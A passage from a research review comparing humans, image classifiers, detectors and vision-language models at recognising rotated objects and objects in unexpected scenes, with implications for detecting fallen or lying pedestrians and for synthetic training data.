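Alcorn and colleagues then trained another classifier, AlexNet, on the difficult poses. Its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on new objects of the same kinds it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise those 30 objects from different sides, rather than fire engines or other kinds of object in general.

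Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the exercise with 38 newer networks. They rotated 17 objects around one axis at a time, in front of three backgrounds, which gave 27,540 images. They kept only objects that an older network named correctly more than 90% of the time when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright. All 38 networks did worse on the rotated objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points (29.5 on average).

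Performance fell least for a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images. Its training included artificially rotated pictures, so some of these poses probably appeared in it, though rarely. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images without added rotations, did no better. More data generally helped, but other factors also mattered.

Accuracy was lowest when objects were turned by 90 degrees. Most networks were slightly less accurate when the object turned towards or away from the camera than when it turned within the plane of the picture. Compared with a standing pedestrian, a person lying across the lane is turned roughly within that plane, while a person lying with their feet towards the car is turned out of it.

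Changing an object's size as well as its rotation made things worse. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized)

A network that is right 80% of the time under each change would thus be right 64% of the time under both. If detectors behave similarly, a person who is both lying down and far away would be harder to find than one who is only lying down or only far away.

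The networks did better on real photographs than on renders. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 images from videos that people had filmed while walking around household and other common objects. Accuracy averaged only 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large datasets were nearly as accurate on the video images as on the ordinary photographs. But the videos contain fewer extreme views than the renders, because a person walking around a bench, for example, never sees it upside down.

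### The same pictures shown to people

Neither of these studies measured how well people do. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations and tested the EfficientNet that had done best in the earlier study on the images. For each object they chose an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it named wrongly. EfficientNet named six objects correctly in every rotation, so the set contained 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly named, and 45 rotated and wrongly named.

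Viewers chose between two labels, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. For one view of a stretcher, the wrong label was "matchstick". Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Each picture was followed by a mask, half a second of flickering coloured squares that interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. Participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. Each person saw 49 objects, once each, and later saw the same pictures again with no limit on viewing time.

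The team gave the same choices to five image classifiers, which it calls pure vision networks, and to seven vision-language models, large models trained on images and text.

| Viewer | Upright objects (%) | Rotated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five pure vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
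| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the lower scores overstate how many objects were recognised. Someone who recognised 40% of the objects and guessed the rest would score 70%, about the same as SWAG or a person given 40 milliseconds to look. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because the team counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong.

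When people had unlimited time, rotation made no measurable difference to their accuracy. They took 2 seconds on average to answer, which would be slow for a driver, but nobody had asked them to hurry. People who saw the picture for only 150 milliseconds still correctly identified 88.4% of the rotated objects.

The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the best evidence that viewing time matters, because the procedure was otherwise the same. In the unlimited test, by contrast, there was no mask, the labels were visible from the start, and people had already glimpsed the pictures. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference, which seems right for such an easy task, but they didn't test this.

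People may need the extra time because the brain takes longer to gather enough evidence from a noisy signal, or because later stages of the visual system send information back to earlier ones, which a mask would interrupt. Eye movements come too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The networks in the test had no equivalent of this extra time, since they process every picture in a fixed number of steps.

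### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

People with 40 milliseconds and pure vision networks had similar scores on rotated objects. This might suggest that the networks work like the first moments of human vision. But two viewers can each miss 30% of the pictures without missing the same ones, and accuracy alone can't show whether they do. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also measured error consistency, which compares how often two viewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

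Observed agreement = pictures that both get right or both get wrong ÷ all pictures

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two viewers' accuracies. If both are 70%, the viewers would agree on 58% of the pictures by chance. Agreement on 58% then gives an error consistency of 0, and agreement on every picture gives 1. A negative value means the viewers agree less often than expected by chance.

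The pure vision networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who had 40 milliseconds to view each image. The team's examples suggest that the networks relied on details and people on overall structure. Every network labelled the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. People did badly on a jellyfish whose outline looked like a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, possibly from its markings. The team chose these examples after seeing the results, and says that a proper test would change an object's texture and structure separately.

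Guessing also weakens the comparison. Suppose a person and a network fail to recognise the same 60% of the pictures. The person guesses on those, and the network chooses the right label for half of them by chance. They would agree on 70% of the pictures, but their error consistency would be only 0.29. Two networks with identical outputs would score 1. Some of the difference could therefore come from human guesswork rather than a different way of seeing.

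A simpler result avoids most of this problem. The pure vision networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet named correctly and 54.2% on those it got wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of pictures, even at a viewing time of 40 milliseconds. Pictures that were hard for one network tended to be hard for the others, but not for people.

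Newer models that are about as accurate as people may still make different errors. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests recognition of distorted rather than rotated pictures, found an error consistency between people and models of 0 to 0.4. It also reports that the best models had overtaken people in accuracy.

### What the comparison leaves out

The choice of pictures favoured people, because EfficientNet had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated ones. Ollikka and colleagues address this by looking only at the pictures that EfficientNet named correctly. People were right on nearly all of these and SWAG on 82%, a smaller gap than on the full set. However, the wrong labels still came from EfficientNet's guesses, and other networks may well be more likely than people to choose them. People could also reconsider what they had seen once they knew the two options, whereas a pure vision network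 scores its fixed list of categories without receiving the two options as input.

People may also have had more relevant experience. Most adults have handled guitars and backpacks and seen them from many sides, so unusual views may be familiar to them but rare or absent in a network's training photographs. The result shows that people are better at the task, but not how much of their advantage comes from experience rather than from how they process a picture.

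The team removed the backgrounds so that only the object could aid recognition. This makes the effect of rotation clear, but it also removes the surroundings that drivers and detectors normally use. The artificial look of the renders is a smaller concern, since all five pure vision networks scored above 91% when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright.

The biggest difference between this test and detecting pedestrians on a street is that the viewer knows that there is an object, where it is and that it must be one of two things. A pedestrian detector has to search the whole image, so a model that always chose correctly between "person" and "rolled-up carpet" might still fail to detect either at 50 metres.

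Gemini is an exception to the gap between people and machines. It scored 97.7%, or about two errors in fewer than 100 pictures, which is not clearly different from the score of people with unlimited time. Google has published little about Gemini's training, and Ollikka and colleagues can't say whether that training included more rotated objects or these same 3D models from the internet, or whether Gemini used the two labels more as people do. Changing the prompt also affected the results. On the pictures that EfficientNet had misclassified, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

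### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 and 2026. Results from recent studies of related questions vary a great deal with the task.

Current models usually detect that an object has been rotated but estimate the angle poorly. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models, which detected a rotation 87.8% of the time on average. They chose the correct approximate range for the angle 40.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read an image both upright and upside down, but almost never correctly predicted from the upright version what the rotated one would show.

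Models can also fail to tell which way up a photograph is. In a set of 50 photographs, *RotBench* (2025) found only five that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged correctly at all three rotations, and four that both got wrong every time. The difficult photographs tended to show a subject that looked plausible at several angles, so the answer depended on a blurred background or a slight tilt.

Despite these results, the models may still recognise rotated objects. A model could identify a person lying down even if it could not report the angle of the body, and a braking system needs only the identification.

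Changes of viewpoint are closer to the original question. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could pick out a scene they had already seen after the camera had moved at least 45 degrees around it. None of the 14 models with openly available weights got more than 31% right, where guessing gives 25%, and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 15% with one landmark in the scene to 75% with six. It recognised every scene when the viewpoint stayed the same, so a test without a change of viewpoint would not have revealed this weakness.

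Here too, a good average over many kinds of object is weak evidence of how well a network handles people, because the average can hide poor results on some kinds. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared networks on objects seen from unfamiliar viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands.

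The most encouraging result for machine vision comes from *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026). Each trial had three pictures, two showing the same object from different sides and one showing a different object, which the viewer had to pick out. Some objects were everyday things such as chairs, and others were unfamiliar abstract shapes. More than 300 people gave about 25,000 answers.

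The best model, VGGT, was trained on groups of photographs taken from different places in the same scene. It learned to predict where each camera stood and how far away each part of the scene was. It also estimates how reliable its depth predictions are, and when it compares two pictures, these estimates are higher if both show the same object. The team used the estimates to find the odd one out without training the model on that task.

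On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, the image network that supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5. People also tended to be less accurate on trials where VGGT's confidence was low. They were right on 63.0% of its lowest-confidence trials and 92.5% of its highest-confidence trials.

VGGT passes the pictures through its layers once, so a network can match people on this task without the feedback that the brain may use. Bonnen and colleagues found that VGGT tended to need more of its layers to reach the right answer on trials where people were slower, which suggests that harder comparisons take more processing in both people and the network. But comparing pictures of isolated objects is very different from detecting a person on a dark road, and nobody seems to have tested whether VGGT's training would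 help a pedestrian detector.

### How people see bodies

People take longer to recognise things that are not upright. According to Ollikka and colleagues, Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the time people needed to name sketches of everyday objects rose in proportion to how far the sketches were turned from upright. One explanation is that people mentally rotate the object until it matches a familiar view. Slower naming doesn't prove this, because gathering evidence from an unfamiliar view could also take longer.

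Psychologists have tested how people perceive human bodies mostly by showing the bodies upside down. People find upside-down bodies harder to judge than upright ones, which is called the body inversion effect. The effect can appear in speed but not in accuracy. In one experiment in *Body perception in chimpanzees and humans*, eight people were right on 96.5% of trials with upright human bodies and 95.2% with inverted ones. That difference could be due to chance, but they responded significantly more slowly to the inverted bodies.

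How much inversion impairs recognition depends on the task. *Making heads or tails of body inversion effects* used an efficiency score in which lower is better. Among 28 people, turning a whole figure upside down made the score 34% worse for judging identity and 14% worse for judging posture. When the head was removed, inversion made the score 21% worse for identity and still 14% worse for posture. However, Axelsson, Robbins and colleagues (2019), in *Body Inversion Effects With Photographic Images of Body Postures*, describe the effect as less reliable for headless bodies, so the importance of the head for judging posture is unclear.

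A common explanation is that people process an upright face or body as a whole but have to examine an inverted one part by part. *Inversion Effect of Hand Postures* states that ordinary objects such as houses and aeroplanes show no significant inversion effect. This partly conflicts with Jolicoeur's result, although naming an object is a different task from telling two apart. If rotation impairs recognition of bodies more than of objects, people's near-perfect scores on rotated guitars and canoes may overstate how well they would recognise a rotated body at a glance.

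These experiments are also only partly relevant to spotting pedestrians on a road. An inverted body is turned by 180 degrees, while a person lying down is turned by about 90. The participants were also shown a clear picture of a body and tested on how well they judged whose it was or what posture it was in. Noticing that somebody is there may be much easier than making those judgments or, in the dark, much harder.

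People can also recognise a human figure from movement alone. In a point-light display, a few moving dots mark the main joints of an otherwise invisible person, and viewers quickly see somebody walking or kicking a ball. This ability, called biological motion perception, also works better when the figure is upright. *Soccer athletes are superior to non-athletes at perceiving soccer-specific and non-sport specific human biological motion*, a 2015 study, found that people were faster and more accurate with upright figures than with inverted ones. Soccer players did slightly better than non-athletes on the inverted figures, which may mean that experience helps a little.

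Most of the detectors described so far process one frame at a time, so they can't use movement as a cue. Movement could help a driver recognise somebody who is falling or crawling at night, when little of the body is visible. An unconscious person doesn't move, however, so the cue is missing in some of the most dangerous cases.

### The nearest direct comparisons

No published experiment seems to have tested human viewers and pedestrian detectors on the same street images and compared how many crouching, falling or lying people each found. The closest work comes from mountain rescue, where searchers look for missing people in drone photographs.

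Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, staged searches in rocky terrain in Herzegovina. Volunteers played lost or injured hikers in the clothes, places and positions that rescuers typically encounter. Forty-eight people examined four sets of about 50 photographs, two with the detector's suggestions marked and two without.

The detector found about 90% of the missing people, while the human searchers found 66% without its help. But the detector also raised many false alarms, and the team did not compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. Some searchers found everyone, while others found fewer than 20%. They spent about half a minute on each large photograph, and the team thinks some may not have searched carefully.

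With the detector's suggestions marked, participants found 72% of the people, so they must have overlooked or rejected some that the detector had correctly marked. On one set they found 63% with the markings and 76% without, perhaps because they concentrated on the marked places. A person working with a detector may therefore do worse than the better of the two would alone.

*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) cites earlier research in which people did better than detectors at this kind of search, so the Croatian result is not conclusive. In the paper's own experiment, people looked for actors in nearly 5,000 drone images taken from 10 to 90 metres away. They were less accurate when the actors were farther away or more hidden, and they took seconds, whereas a detector takes milliseconds. Participants knew that every image contained a person, which makes the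 task easier than watching a road where there is usually nobody to find.

Neither study gives separate results for people who were standing, sitting or lying, so neither can show whether an unusual posture hinders a detector more than a human observer. Many of the failures came from distance, shadows and vegetation.

The drone experiment also shows how a scoring rule can distort such a comparison. Participants placed a circular magnifying glass over the person they had found, and many left the circle far larger than the body. In one example, the circle surrounded the person but had an IoU of only 0.004 with the annotated box, too low to count as a hit on the usual pedestrian benchmark.

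## How surroundings help and mislead people and machines

The experiments on rotated objects removed the background, so they can't show how much the road, vehicles and other people help a viewer recognise somebody. This context includes everything in the image except the person's own pixels. It can make a faint figure recognisable, but it can also make a viewer miss a clearly visible person in an unusual place. Both effects occur in humans and in networks, although most of the evidence comes from everyday objects rather than pedestrians.

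### Kinds of contextual evidence

| Evidence | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected place | Pedestrians are common on pavements and crossings | Somebody may be in the middle lane of a motorway |
| Size relative to neighbours | A standing adult is usually a little taller than a nearby car | Somebody lying down is far lower than the car |
| Support by the ground | A pedestrian's feet touch the road, unlike those of a figure on a billboard | Somebody falling or on a ladder has no ground directly underfoot |
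| Objects that occur together | A pram or a dog on a lead usually has a person nearby | A body beside rubbish bags can resemble another bag |
| Events | A car stopped in its lane, or a crowd looking down, may mean that somebody is on the road | Cars and crowds also stop for other reasons |

Size and support work together. On a flat road, with a level camera,

Height in the image = (real height ÷ camera height) × distance in pixels from the horizon down to the point where the person touches the ground

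Suppose a camera is 1.2 metres above the road and a person touches the road 40 pixels below the horizon. A standing adult 1.8 metres tall would be 60 pixels high in the image, while a person lying across the road, with a height of 30 centimetres, would be 10 pixels high. A program that rejected boxes of the wrong size for a standing adult at that position would remove many false alarms, but it would also reject people lying down.

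Designers sometimes write assumptions about place into the software, as Uber did in Tempe by not allowing for people who cross away from a crosswalk. More often a network learns these assumptions, because its features draw on the area around a person as well as the person's own pixels. The orchard detector that did best on unusual poses used a particularly wide area, and Pezzementi and colleagues credit some of its accuracy to that. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) describes context as useful where occlusion or rotation has weakened an object's own features, as would be the case for many people on the ground.

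### How context can change a decision

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine what a patch of image looks like with how common people are in that place:

Odds of a person = odds before looking at the patch × P(these pixels if a person is there) ÷ P(these pixels if nobody is there)

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. In an invented example, the pixels from a faint figure in the dark are 5 times as likely with a person there as without one, and those from a clear figure are 200 times as likely. The detector's confidence threshold is 50%.

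| Place | Chance of a person before looking | After seeing the faint figure | After seeing the clear figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, beside a stopped car | 25% | 63% | 99% |
| Ordinary stretch of pavement | 5% | 21% | 91% |
| Middle lane of a motorway | 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% |

The faint figure passes the threshold at the crossing but not on the pavement. The clear figure falls below the threshold on the motorway, even though its pixels are strong evidence of a person. If a crashed car in the lane raises the initial probability of a person there from 0.1% to 1%, the clear figure's probability rises to 67% and it passes. Using only the location as context caused the error, and adding the crash corrects it.

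The 17% estimate is reasonable if people really are that rare in the lane, but the car should not ignore a 17% chance of hitting somebody. If failing to brake for a person is M times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + M). If M is 50, that threshold is about 2%.

Detectors learn from their training images how appearance and surroundings go together, rather than carrying out this calculation explicitly. Those images may contain nobody on a motorway, so the starting probability that detectors effectively use there could be much lower than the true one, particularly after a crash.

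### Objects in the wrong place

The classic human experiments on this subject used line drawings. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, drew 42 objects, including a man, a car and a fire hydrant, into 17 backgrounds such as a street and a kitchen. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, followed by a dot among random lines that masked the picture. They then said whether the named object had been where the dot was.

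Students missed 24.9% of the objects that related normally to the scene and 45.0% of those that broke at least one of five rules. Some of that gap came from differences in the objects, their size, their distance from the centre of gaze and how much nearby lines camouflaged them. After correcting for these differences, the team still found a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

A person who suspects that an object doesn't belong might simply answer "no" more often. The team therefore also calculated d′, which separates the ability to see an object from a tendency to answer one way:

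d′ = z(share of present objects reported) − z(share of absent objects reported)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell whether the object was there. The d′ fell from 1.62 with no broken rules to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. The next table gives the corrected values when each rule was broken alone.

| Rule broken | Example | d′ |
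|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Objects hide what is behind them | A building shows through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| Objects belong in certain scenes | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Objects rest on something | A floating hydrant | 1.24 |
| Objects have usual positions within a scene | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Objects have familiar sizes | A hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

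Students found an object in the wrong position in a suitable scene at least as hard to recognise as one in the wrong scene. The wrong position is the closer parallel to a pedestrian in a traffic lane, since people belong in streets but seldom stand in the lanes. The odd object didn't make other objects in the picture harder to recognise, so it didn't stop students from understanding the scene as a whole.

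In a second experiment, 48 people learned in advance which object to judge and where it would appear, then decided whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed 88% of the violations in the same 150 milliseconds and raised false alarms for 10.3% of normal objects. People can see quickly that something is out of place, at least when they know where to look. A detector that outputs only people and their scores cannot report this, though a warning of something odd in the lane could be enough reason to slow down.

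Later experiments support the idea that context helps recognition. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in proper positions relative to one another. At a 2022 Vision Sciences Society symposium, Melissa Võ presented work on "scene grammar", the typical arrangement of things in a scene, such as soap on a sink. She suggests that "anchor objects" guide people's search for other objects. Drivers might use a crossing or a parked car this way to look for pedestrians, but this is extrapolated from other kinds of scene.

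### The same scenes shown to people and networks

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, directly compared people and networks using 2,259 photographs of 55 kinds of object from COCO. In most of their ten experiments, a box marked the object's location for a second, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed a word for the object. Eighty people took part in each experiment. The team also built a network, CATNet, that processes the object and the whole picture separately and then combines them over several steps.

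Context helped most when the object was small. People named 14.0% of the smallest objects when they saw only the contents of the box and about 66%, or 4.7 times as many, when they saw the whole picture. For the largest objects, the rate rose only from 67% to about 74%. CATNet gained less than people did. With context, it correctly named 2.5 times as many of the smallest objects and 1.05 times as many of the largest. If the same holds for pedestrians, context should matter most for distant ones, who occupy few pixels.

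The other experiments altered the surroundings in different ways:

- Moderate blurring of the surroundings did no harm, but heavy blurring removed their benefit for both people and CATNet.
- Cutting the surroundings into 16 pieces and shuffling them made people less accurate. CATNet became less accurate only with 64 pieces.
- Textures with the same low-level statistics as natural surroundings didn't help people, and even made them slightly worse than seeing the object alone.
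- Showing the surroundings for just 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help. A mask shown after 50 or 100 milliseconds weakened the benefit of context, but a mask after 200 milliseconds did not.

The first and last results suggest that a driver could benefit from a brief, blurred view of the street before looking directly at a pedestrian. The masking result also fits the earlier evidence that people need time to recognise rotated objects, because both may depend on processing that continues after the first glimpse.

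All three researchers then worked with others on *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a test that used 15,773 images of 36 kinds of household object in computer-rendered rooms. Rendering let them break one rule of ordinary scenes at a time. They lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air, put it somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom, for example), enlarged it two to four times, or replaced its surroundings with plain grey or random dots. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

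People were less accurate when any of the rules was broken. Enlarging an object normally makes it easier to name, but people did worse when the object was enlarged and its surroundings were not. Small objects floating in an unlikely place were much harder to name than the same kinds of object shown without surroundings. The team's new network, CRTNet, showed broadly the same pattern but was less accurate than people, especially on small objects.

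Bomatter and colleagues correlated each network's accuracy with people's across 12 conditions, which combined six kinds of context with two object sizes. The correlation was 0.89 for CRTNet, 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. A version of CRTNet that used only the object also reached 0.89, so the high correlation does not on its own show that CRTNet uses context much as people do. Much of it may arise because larger objects are easier for both people and networks to recognise.

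### Where people and networks diverge

A clearer difference appears when researchers cut an object from one photograph and paste it into another. Bomatter and colleagues compared their networks with the human results from the earlier study. In the table, a matching scene is a different photograph showing a setting where that kind of object normally appears, and a wrong scene shows one where it doesn't. Figures are percentages of objects named correctly.

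| Object size and viewer | Original photograph | Matching scene | Wrong scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest: people | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Smallest: CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Smallest: Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Largest: people | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| Largest: CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| Largest: Faster R-CNN | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
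| Largest: DenseNet | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

When a small object was moved to another scene of the right general type, people lost most of the benefit of context, while CRTNet lost little. In the new scene, the object's size relative to its neighbours could be wrong and its edges looked unnatural. People therefore seem to use the exact relations within a picture, while CRTNet may rely more on the type of scene. The shuffling experiment supports this, because CATNet tolerated a rearrangement that made people less accurate.

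Pasting objects into wrong scenes causes some of the errors. DenseNet received only the object and a few surrounding pixels, so the rest of the scene could hardly affect it. Its accuracy on the largest objects still fell by 11 points in wrong scenes. Faster R-CNN, which processed the whole picture, was 10 points less accurate in wrong scenes than when it was given the object alone. This drop is therefore weak evidence that the wrong scene misled it.

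These experiments give little support to the idea that people use context more flexibly, if that means ignoring it when it is wrong. Compared with seeing the largest objects alone, people lost 18 points in a wrong scene and CRTNet lost 17. CRTNet even has a built-in way to ignore context. It estimates its confidence p in recognising the object by itself and combines two predictions:

Final prediction = p × prediction from the object alone + (1 − p) × prediction from object and context

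People might still be more flexible with more time. A driver can look again, and Biederman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which out-of-place objects attracted people's gaze. People also know why a crowd might gather around somebody on the ground, but none of these experiments tested such events. As in the tests on rotated objects, nobody had to find the object, and people had decades of visual experience that the networks lacked. People could also type any word, whereas the networks chose from a fixed list.

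### Detectors with the background changed

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested detectors, which must find objects as well as name them. They ran five, from Faster R-CNN to newer designs such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR, on altered COCO photographs. In one test they put single objects of 30 kinds, which they describe as vehicles, animals, furniture and outdoor objects, into new natural scenes. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. A detector that had missed 10% of objects would then miss 19% to 33%. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly returned fewer boxes rather than putting boxes in the wrong places.

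In a separate test, the team kept the original background and rotated one object. Misses rose by 94% on average, so the familiar surroundings did not make up for an unfamiliar orientation. Moving an object within its picture, without rotating it, reduced average precision by only about 6%.

The team also measured how strongly each kind of object is associated with each kind of scene, on a scale from −1 (never together) through 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always together):

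Association = log₂[P(both) ÷ (P(object) × P(scene))] ÷ −log₂ P(both)

They then sorted the objects in unaltered COCO photographs into five equal groups by this measure. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the group that fitted their scenes least than in the middle group. These photographs contained no pasted objects, so artificial edges can't explain the result.

Detectors also missed 8% to 23% more of the objects that fitted their scene best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that networks learn narrow patterns for familiar scenes and fail when a picture only partly matches them. A simpler possibility is that typical scenes, such as a street full of cars, contain more small and overlapping objects. The comparison doesn't appear to correct for size or crowding, which could also affect the results for objects that fitted least.

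In the Bayesian example, the wrong context lowers a person's score below the threshold. The altered photographs suggest that detectors often fail to produce any box that overlaps the object enough. In the least suitable new scenes, 22.5% fewer objects received such a box, regardless of its score. When there was one, its score fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects. However, context could still be acting on scores at an earlier stage, because a detector may discard a weak candidate before it reaches the output, and that candidate would count as absent here.

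Reliance on context also depends on training. The team retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 altered pictures added to its training images, some with new backgrounds and others with objects moved, rotated or resized. The retrained detector missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the mix of altered pictures. But it also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, so some of the improvement may come simply from returning more boxes.

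### Unexpected objects and vision-language models

Vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked 18 of them whether particular objects were present in COCO photographs. Half of the 2,000 questions were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half were about absent objects that the scene made plausible. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, scored 79.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gives about 50. GPT-5 scored 78.6, finding 71% of the unexpected objects and correctly rejecting 89% of the plausible but absent ones.

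On the same questions, the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found 92% of the unexpected objects but correctly rejected only 55% of the absent objects. OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, found 63% and correctly rejected 81%.

Li and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation of the errors, in which a strong expectation from the scene outweighs weak evidence from the object. In a small test, they asked 50 ordinary questions and 50 about unexpected or misleading objects in the same photographs. GPT-5 scored 100 on the ordinary questions and 61 on the others. The team concludes that only the mismatch with the scene can explain the drop, because the images were identical. That conclusion is too strong, because the questions were about different objects, and a bat in a player's hands may be much easier to see than a vehicle behind the field. In the larger test, though, GPT-5 found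 84% of large unexpected objects, compared with 94% of large objects in an ordinary benchmark, so size alone probably doesn't explain the problem.

### People on the roadway

Only one study here compares how well detectors find pedestrians in different places. *PLoc* (Yang and Peng, 2024) relabelled people in ApolloScape, a set of Chinese street images, according to whether they were on the roadway. All ten detectors tested scored lower for people on the roadway. The table gives average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds, for five detectors and the mean of all ten.

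| Detector | On the roadway, all sizes (%) | Off the roadway, all sizes (%) | On the roadway, large (%) | Off the roadway, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQ | 6.6 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| YOLOX | 6.1 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 24.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5 | 6.1 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 3.0 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Mean of all ten | 4.7 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 21.1 |

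The mean score is 29% lower for people on the roadway than for people elsewhere, which is worrying because people on the roadway are the ones a car is most likely to hit. Learned expectations about place could explain the drop. Small or distant-looking people probably don't explain it, because the drop is also 29% among people who appear large. However, "large" only sets a minimum size, so those on the roadway may still differ in size from those elsewhere.

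Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Vehicles may hide people on the roadway more often. People crossing the road also appear mostly from the side, and the Karlsruhe and Boston study found that detectors miss side views more often than front or back views. Yang and Peng give no separate results for visibility or viewing direction.

The scoring may also lower the figures for the roadway. The two locations seem to have been separate categories. If so, a good box with the wrong location label would count as two errors, as it did for the cane users in Montreal. The very low scores overall are consistent with many such errors. Average precision also depends on how many people each category contains. Suppose a detector finds half of 200 people on the roadway and half of 1,000 people elsewhere, with 100 false boxes in each category. It misses the same share of both groups, but its precision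 is 50% on the roadway and 83% elsewhere. Yang and Peng don't report how many people were in each group.

They propose weighting errors on people in the roadway twice as heavily as other errors during training, but do not report testing this. Their relabelled images are public, so other researchers could merge the two labels and count the people missed in each place. That would remove the effects of wrong location labels and unequal numbers, leaving visibility, viewing direction and the place itself as possible causes.

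## Adding rare and synthetic postures to the training data

The most direct way to improve a detector trained on upright pedestrians is to train it on people in other postures. Real examples are hard to get because filming people on the ground in front of cars is dangerous. Recording the public also raises privacy concerns, as Aung, Sangwongngam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fully Synthetic Pedestrian Anomaly Behavior Dataset Generation in Metaverse*. Researchers have therefore rendered people in these postures with game engines, pasted photographs of them into street scenes, or generated them with neural networks. Some of these methods have clearly reduced the number of pedestrians missed in real images, but mainly for the kinds of people and scenes the researchers added.

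### Web photographs and the renderings that resemble them

The 2017 study by Huang and Ramanan is old, but it shows separately what real and rendered images contributed. They searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", added some pictures from a dataset of human poses, and drew boxes around the people in all 951 images. The resulting Precarious Pedestrian dataset includes people tripping, children running in the road and pedestrians looking at their phones, along with many cyclists and motorcyclists. They used half the images for training and half for testing. The scores are not split by posture, so they don't measure how often a detector misses people who are falling.

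Huang and Ramanan had only about 475 training photographs, so they rendered more images with the game engine Unity. For each image, a program placed four to eight figures in front of one of 1,726 background photographs. It chose each figure from 20 models, including cyclists and skateboarders, and froze it at a random moment of an animation such as running, jumping or applauding. It could also tip the figure over by up to 90 degrees. These random choices produce many absurd scenes, and tipping a running figure on its side doesn't give it the posture of someone who has collapsed.

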